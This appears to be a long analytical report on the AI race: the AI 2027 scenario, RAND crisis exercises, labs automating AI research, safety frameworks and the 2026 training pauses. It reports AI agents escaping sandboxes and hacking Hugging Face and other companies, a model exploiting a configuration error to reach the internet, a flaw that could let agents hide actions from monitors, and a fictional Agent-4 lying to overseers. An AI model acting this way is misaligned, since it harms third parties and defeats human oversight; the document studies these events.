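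In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, down from 70 with Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain.

The President meanwhile uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry in the name of national defence, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The pause uses up America's time lead, but its advantage in chips puts OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. The episode illustrates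 the best argument for a national programme, but also a drawback, since a single committee ends up in charge of nearly all American AI.

The race continues even in this ending. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to be seen to give in. In February the President picks a strategy labelled "We win, they lose". In April some of the safety researchers beg for more time before superintelligence, but they are refused because DeepCent is close behind. The two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty in July, and China's government falls in 2030. Humanity survives, but according to the AI 2027 summary, senior OpenBrain and government officials have power over its fate.

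The slowdown ending depends on a lot of luck: researchers build an aligned system about three months after the vote, nobody on the committee seizes power, and China does not go to war while it still can. The race ending requires little more than for quick fixes to fail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way people could have stayed in control from the same starting point. They think voting to slow down was the better choice, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the same group called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China in July 2026.

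### How reality compares

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. Some of the predictions are more relevant to the race than others.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
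| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China begins to merge its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase from its earlier estimate came from dropping its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, rather than from faster progress. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score had risen from 72% by only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

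These percentages measure technology, and the scenario could be right about technology but wrong about how people respond to it. Its first big political prediction, that China would decide to centralise, seems to have failed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not experts on China but would probably have heard if it had happened. They say their biggest predictive error was about public concern over AI. The survey they chose shows no increase, although they think AI has become more prominent than the survey suggests. In the scenario, fear of a centralised China drives the committee's vote to continue, and public anger drives its vote to slow down. Both pressures look weaker so far than in the story.

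The gap between the American companies also matters. If OpenBrain's nearest rival were another American company only a month behind, a pause would give that company the lead before it helped China. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores such a case, in which two domestic competitors enter 2027 one month behind. A committee inside one company can't solve that problem unless the President restrains or merges the others, as he does in the slowdown ending.

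The group's forecasts now focus on the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone comes in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, puts the chance of reaching it at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

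Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from how much AI speeds up human programmers. He estimates that they now work twice as fast with AI, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. But he considers a current speed-up of 1.04 roughly the lowest value consistent with the evidence, and starting from there would take almost nine doublings and delay the automated coder until 2030. Most of the evidence for the higher figure comes from surveys of AI company employees, who may overestimate how much the tools help them.

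These forecasts all assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. They estimate when a company might be able to hand over its software work to AI, and don't account for the possibility that it chooses to wait.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

Crisis exercises put the choice to people who may disagree, whereas in a scenario one group of writers chooses for every character. RAND describes its Day After AGI series as simulating a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, staff present possible responses, and after two hours the players recommend a course of action to the President.

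Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of simulations, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in its first year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, with about 13 people in each session. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to the web page of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

Two Moonshots is the exercise closest to a decision to race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the exercise after six sessions. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

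Many players favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some looked for ways to give American laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought falling behind China was a greater threat than AI itself recommended speeding up American AI development or hindering China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China. Players who expected AGI to give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

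So the players' recommendations depended on the value of winning and the danger of the technology, the same two quantities that matter in the race models. Some players still wanted an entente, even though they learned in the first turn that China had already decided to race. This is notable because the argument for restraint in a stag hunt depends on the rival's willingness to hold back too.

People who agree to spend two hours on an AGI crisis exercise probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do, so the number who would race is weak evidence of how a real cabinet would vote. The link between players' beliefs and their recommendations is better evidence because it comes from comparing players with one another, although players who already wanted to race might adopt beliefs that justify it.

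The organisers also strongly influence the result by deciding that China has a crash programme, how long it will take and which responses the staff present. A player who doubts the intelligence can say so, but has no time to send anyone to check it. Players also don't bear the consequences of their choices, which could make them bolder, since no one dies if a gamble fails, or more cautious, since they face no investors, voters or protesters. In AI 2027, public anger helps to change the vote, and a closed meeting with invented newspapers can hardly reproduce that anger.

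An exercise is better at revealing what officials lack than at predicting what they would do. In Two Moonshots, the players had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company was telling the truth. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly for itself. The President in AI 2027 cannot do this and relies on OpenBrain's reassurances.

RAND's other exercises begin with different emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about AI agents that have gone rogue. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) again recommends better intelligence, along with ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities. Even an unrepresentative group can discover that none of its members can check a company's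 claim, so this finding is fairly robust.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) covers Intelligence Rising, an older game with a longer record, and draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. They saw AI races destabilise the simulated world, found international cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and noticed how hard it was to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries.

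The forty-three games are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials, because facilitators help determine what happens when a player takes a risk. The lessons also come from the facilitators' impressions. If facilitators expect hurried AI development to end badly, races will tend to look destabilising in game after game. The friction between companies and governments is harder to attribute to the facilitators' expectations, because it arises from players pursuing the aims of their own roles.

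The exercises behind AI 2027 offer even less independent evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used them to explore different paths and to force themselves to be concrete, but the scenario does not report how often the players chose to race. If a later game resembles AI 2027, that may only be because the players had read it.

In Two Moonshots, as in AI 2027, officials have input after a company has already built the system. RAND's players, meeting as a government committee, can decide whether to support it, but none of them plays the chief executive who decided months earlier what to train the models for.

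## AI companies that aim to automate their own research

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI also describes this kind of automation as dangerous.

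### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by the company's own measurements it had the intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

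OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision and to allow "iterative improvements", a milder term for the self-improvement loop. But it also writes that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

Anthropic has published no such deadline. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that designs its own successor. They call that outcome possible but not inevitable, and think slowing down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. They present automation mostly as something happening to the company, although Anthropic's managers decide how to use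 its models and chips.

Google has said less about automating its own research. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it says it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%, a small example of AI speeding up AI development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in the same year that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, but he did not set this as a target. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* goes further and lists Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies trying to build AI capable of recursive self-improvement.

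Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. The founders of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence named it after its aim.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most figures. All of those in the table are self-reported.

| Measurement | Earlier value | Latest value | Main weakness |
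|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 | ignores how much the code matters |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | level of 2024 | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | counts lines, not quality |
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | AI helps to rate the work of AI |
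| Anthropic: speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3-fold in May 2025 | about 52-fold in April 2026 | depends on how slow the original code was |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | counts time, not results |
| OpenAI: successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that needed human help | not given | over half, in the latest six months | leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome |

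Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it can finish most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or AL4 in August, and none was at AL5. The ratings come from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

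The eightfold rise in code is the figure most easily misread, because it can be mistaken for an eightfold rise in research output. Suppose a researcher in 2024 spent half the day coding and half on other work, and that each piece of research needed both in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work, and total output, including code, would double rather than rise eightfold. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a limit of this kind in a personal model of Anthropic's figures. Some of his colleagues dispute the model.

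Since the code rose eightfold, the proportions must be flexible, or much of the new code must go into work of little value. If extra code can partly replace other effort, and the two count equally (a Cobb–Douglas function, in economics), then eight times the code with the same amount of everything else produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Favaro and Clark say that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. They suspect that even the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's staff survey was somewhat too high.

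The 52-fold speed-up comes from a more controlled experiment. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The experiment is useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but Anthropic warns against treating 52-fold as the speed-up of real training runs. People also choose the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

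Choosing goals is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next, without showing it what followed. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, about two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be poor before Claude's advice was better overall.

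OpenAI's data show a similar division of labour. High-level planning makes up very little of what its coding agents write, while code, technical help and the monitoring of training runs make up much more. Attendance has fallen at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that 3.1 agent workdays measure how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace. The agents need help with more than half of the day-long tasks they complete. They are still useful, but OpenAI has some way to go to meet its March 2028 target.

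### Has the research become faster?

Until autumn 2026, there was a good case that all this activity had changed the pace of AI progress very little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed in judgement, which is also their weak point in the companies' own data.

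Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Using an automated classifier, OpenAI found that success on its researchers' requests generally rose from January to July, so Naam and OpenAI may have been looking at different tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much, and suspected that one jump in results came from an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

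Anthropic then let METR investigate the company for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first independent measurement of AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI. This weakens Todd's explanation and supersedes Anthropic's September finding.

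METR also polled staff informally, and those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. If Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast, then the staff overestimate the help they get, or most of their extra output doesn't turn into better models, or both. METR's earlier research shows that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs chips and judgement.

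Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so nobody else can check how METR reached its conclusions. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

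A doubled pace is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' view, based on data up to Claude Opus 4.8, that the loop does not yet sustain itself. The pace could have risen once without continuing to rise by itself. METR found that people still control the research and that most of the gain came from using models as assistants, but it also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. That change matters most in the economic models.

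### Why a company would want this

The simplest motive for automating research is speed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Saving money is a weaker motive. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The true cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, but agents still aren't an obvious way to save on salaries.

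Investors must expect large future gains to justify what they pay for these companies. Altman announced his research targets alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its warning about self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that some critics dismissed such warnings as marketing hype. The suspicion is reasonable, since a claim that AI will soon build itself can attract capital even as it frightens the public. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's claim had some basis.

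Recruitment probably matters too, although there is little direct evidence. A researcher who can use dozens of strong agents will get more done than one who can't, so better internal tools should help a company attract talent. The tools also make the company less dependent on people it fails to hire. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. The attraction may not last. One Anthropic employee described days when "nothing I do matters" because the machines do everything better.

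Companies also fear that a rival will automate first. Chan and colleagues say automated research would give a company a major competitive edge, and Favaro and Clark warn that whoever carries on during a pause "could inherit the lead". After DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", according to TIME. He used this to argue for less regulation. Chow writes that American companies made self-improvement a priority to widen their lead over Chinese ones, but this is a journalist's account of their motive, not a statement by the companies.

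A company can use its best model for research before releasing it. METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still believe that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Withholding a model keeps it from imitators and lets the company avoid some of the scrutiny that comes with a release. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting rules either miss such internal use or don't specify what to report.

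### How deliberate each company is

These motives don't settle what any company intends, but the public record supports the following judgements.

| Company | Strongest public evidence | Degree of intent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A target of March 2028, and its statement that progress towards "aligned RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is important for its mission | Deliberately strengthening the loop |
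| Anthropic | A growing share of research led by Claude, and continued work despite its own warnings | Deliberate in conduct, reluctant in its statements |
| Google DeepMind | Wide internal use of AI and Hassabis's forecast | Probably has automation as a goal, with no published deadline |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's remark about systems that improve themselves | Knows of the loop; unclear whether it has a plan to strengthen it |
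| Recursive Superintelligence | Its name | Self-improvement is the purpose of the business |

OpenAI and Anthropic both know that their work may lead to an intelligence explosion, and both are strengthening the feedback loop that could cause one, which counts as deliberate triggering in the weak sense. Anthropic's regret about the pace is relevant to how it would behave if others slowed down, but its present work is still deliberate. There is little on record about what Google DeepMind and Meta intend, though this may be more because they publish little than because they have little intent. A start-up may want to trigger an explosion but probably lacks the chips to do so.

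No company has said that it has handed its research over to AI. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously" in any part of the research the company measured.

Human supervision can become minimal long before it disappears. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000, which would be roughly 21,000 of the month's billion or more decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. As the number of agents grows, Anthropic could let that proportion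 shrink and drift into giving up control without ever deciding to.

### The case for carrying on

Both companies argue that automation will also help with safety. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and could help build defences against dangerous systems. In an example from Anthropic, a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of a performance gap that the method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute.

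That is an impressive result on a problem with a clear score, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Much of safety research tries to determine whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested, and no automatic score can settle that. Agents that cheat on safety research could also mislead the people who rely on it.

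Automation may speed up safety research, but it speeds up everything else too. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI. If all its research gave safety that larger share, the ratio of safety compute to other compute would roughly double. This gives some support to the companies' argument. Anthropic also calls the estimates conservative and notes that some safety work depends more on people than on chips. But a faster pace leaves outside reviewers and lawmakers less time to respond, even if safety gets more compute. OpenAI admits that it can't assume safety research will keep pace.

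The companies also defend their work by arguing that others would take the lead if they stopped. Anthropic writes that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe, and that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. This argument is partly right. The AI Futures Project puts the leading American companies within about two months of one another, so if one of them stopped, the others would probably reach the same capabilities not much later than it would have.

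But the small gap also limits what a company achieves by staying. It can claim to make the outcome safer only if it does something its rivals would not, such as testing for longer or using more of its compute for safety. Every company can believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right. Each also adds to the competitive pressure on the rest. The argument supports keeping up with less careful companies, but it supports pulling ahead of them only if the leader then uses some of its lead to be more cautious. Anthropic has made its research considerably faster, and outsiders can't yet tell how much of the gain it will use that way.

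### What the safety frameworks require

The large companies have written rules for when AI can speed up AI research. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI promises strong security at that level. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

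OpenAI would recognise the Critical level by either an agent that is better than any human research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. The second sign could come too late to be useful. In the worked example with r = 1.5, progress becomes five times as fast about sixteen months after full automation. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace would last, progress would by then be about twenty times as fast. In a fast explosion, the company would therefore have to act on its judgement of the agent.

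The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress from AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. The company's main response is to protect model weights more strictly, with the tightest security for the second kind. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models, which is sensible because an intelligence explosion could begin before any model is released.

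Anthropic is the first company whose rules are being seriously tested. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, intended as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk and concluded that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. It also overlooked what now looks like the most important possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

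In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been passed. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, so admitting that its models had crossed the threshold would not necessarily stop the work.

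## The training pauses and calls for a slower pace in 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pledging to pause rather than release models that it could not adequately safeguard. Other leading companies then wrote similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic dropped the pledge, citing competition, in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

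The leading American companies are only about two months apart, so a company that will stop only if it has a significant lead will almost never stop. Such a policy applies Vinge's argument that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training within months of the rewrite, whereas that argument implies that the leading companies would have kept training through 2026 whatever went wrong.

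### Halts after security failures

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, and that it later let some of the work resume under tighter rules. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

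Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited its models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, but smaller runs continued, and OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that research and products had not stopped. Competitors carried on as usual, and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported. The pause does not seem to have delayed OpenAI's plans for automation, since it announced its research intern in September as planned.

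Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale when some of its models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Its other training continued, and it finished three new models between July and October.

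OpenAI paused again on 20 September, halting reinforcement learning as well as internal use of its frontier models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Because OpenAI's research relies on those models, this pause interrupted the self-improvement loop more directly than the one disclosed in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended, according to 9to5Google. Both companies must have trained those models earlier, but neither held its model back to match OpenAI's pause.

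The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and disclosed the resumption on 23 October. Before restarting, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The teams found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

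Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

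Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision probably cost the company sales, but it does much less to restrain an intelligence explosion, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for research.

### What the calls for restraint asked for

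Employees had asked for outside help in July, when about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark describes it as a request for the US government to help them pace AI progress, including through international action. The request makes sense in a stag hunt, because no company can make promises for the others.

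In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also called for restraint in an essay. Various OpenAI executives suggested that the leading companies should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to gain confidence in their safety measures, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

The call for a slower pace that drew the most attention was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei was worried about AI speeding up AI research and about the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks then to experimenting on bacteria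 to learn about human psychology. But he argued that an extra year or two of safety work with today's models, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
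2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order is sensible, since nobody would trust a limit on pace without a way to check what the companies are doing. But Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and action against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In the race models, Amodei's condition also gives China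 less reason to slow down if it expects the United States to use the time to lengthen its lead.

Competition is only one of Amodei's reasons for continuing to develop AI. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states might build AI first, but he also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant took part. If he would not, even a perfect agreement with China would not make Anthropic stop, and competition alone would not explain its decision to continue.

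### Support from rivals

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed, and Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Musk qualified his agreement by saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. This qualification removes most of the agreement's value, because an intelligence explosion would begin in the research, and hiding the results from imitators could increase a leader's advantage.

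Zuckerberg was less willing to support a slowdown, and implied that an industry-wide one was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in September. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns. He later called on every company, including Meta, to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. This is still only a proposal, even at Meta. Such a limit would slow the software loop directly, and auditors could probably check it more easily than they could judge a model's intentions. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of users and trails in frontier research.

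Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went further on 22 November in an essay on X, "Superintelligence is Arriving". He argued that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only specialist know-how, infrastructure and experiments. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician had produced with Claude and announced days earlier. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding than such a proof, so AI will probably automate it and improve itself. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control if AI improved itself without limits.

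Mathematics is a weaker guide to AI research than Wang suggests. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check the choice of what to work on, which is what the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have most trouble with.

Wang calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and worry only about making it safe. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he says that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on it.

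### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The earlier halts had followed security failures, but Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted this delay. He said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.

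Smaller research projects continue. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic has also limited the internal use of one model and postponed the general release of some others. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

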